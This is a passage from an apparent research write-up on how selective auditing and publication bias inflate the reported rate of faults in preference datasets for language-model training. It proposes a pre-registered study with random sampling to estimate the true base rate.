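An invented example shows how strong these two effects can be. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 datasets have a fault serious enough to change a conclusion. Researchers audit half of the faulty datasets (50) but only a tenth of the sound ones (90). They publish 80% of the audits that find a fault and 10% of those that don't. The literature then contains 40 audits that changed a conclusion and nine that didn't, so 82% of published audits changed a conclusion, although only 10% of all the datasets have such a fault.

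In general, if $p$ is the true rate, the odds among published audits are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\text{audit rate if faulty}}{\text{audit rate if sound}} \times \frac{\text{publication rate if faulty}}{\text{publication rate if sound}}$$

In the example, the two ratios are 5 and 8, so selection multiplies the odds by 40. Nobody has measured either ratio for real audits, so we can't calculate the true rate from the published one.

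The known cases also overlap, since many of them involve UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF or LMArena's votes, which are public and popular. Repeated audits of one dataset are better evidence about that dataset than about preference datasets in general.

### A study that could measure it

To estimate a base rate, researchers would have to choose what to audit before knowing what they would find. They could proceed like this:

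1. List the papers from a given period that train a model on preference pairs, and draw 150 at random.
2. For each paper, write down the stated objective, the main claim and the result that would overturn it, before opening the data.
3. Give the released pairs to auditors who don't know the paper's results, and have them compare the realized objective with the stated one.
4. Where the two differ, repair the pairs. Train on both the original and the repaired version with the same settings and several random seeds.
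5. Have a second team audit a random sample of the datasets that passed, to estimate how many faults the first team missed.
6. Publish the results at all four levels for every paper, including those where nothing changed.

The researchers need to train on the original pairs again because some published results won't reproduce even with the same data. Otherwise, they could mistake a failure to reproduce for an effect of the repair. If the original model is too large to retrain, they could use a smaller one, but its results might not carry over to the original.

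If the main claim changed in 15 of the 150 papers, the estimate would be 10%, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 16%. Missing data could widen this range considerably. Suppose 50 papers never released their pairs and the claim changed in 10 of the other 100. The rate for all 150 could then be anywhere from 7% (if none of the claims in the 50 unaudited papers would change) to 40% (if all of them would).
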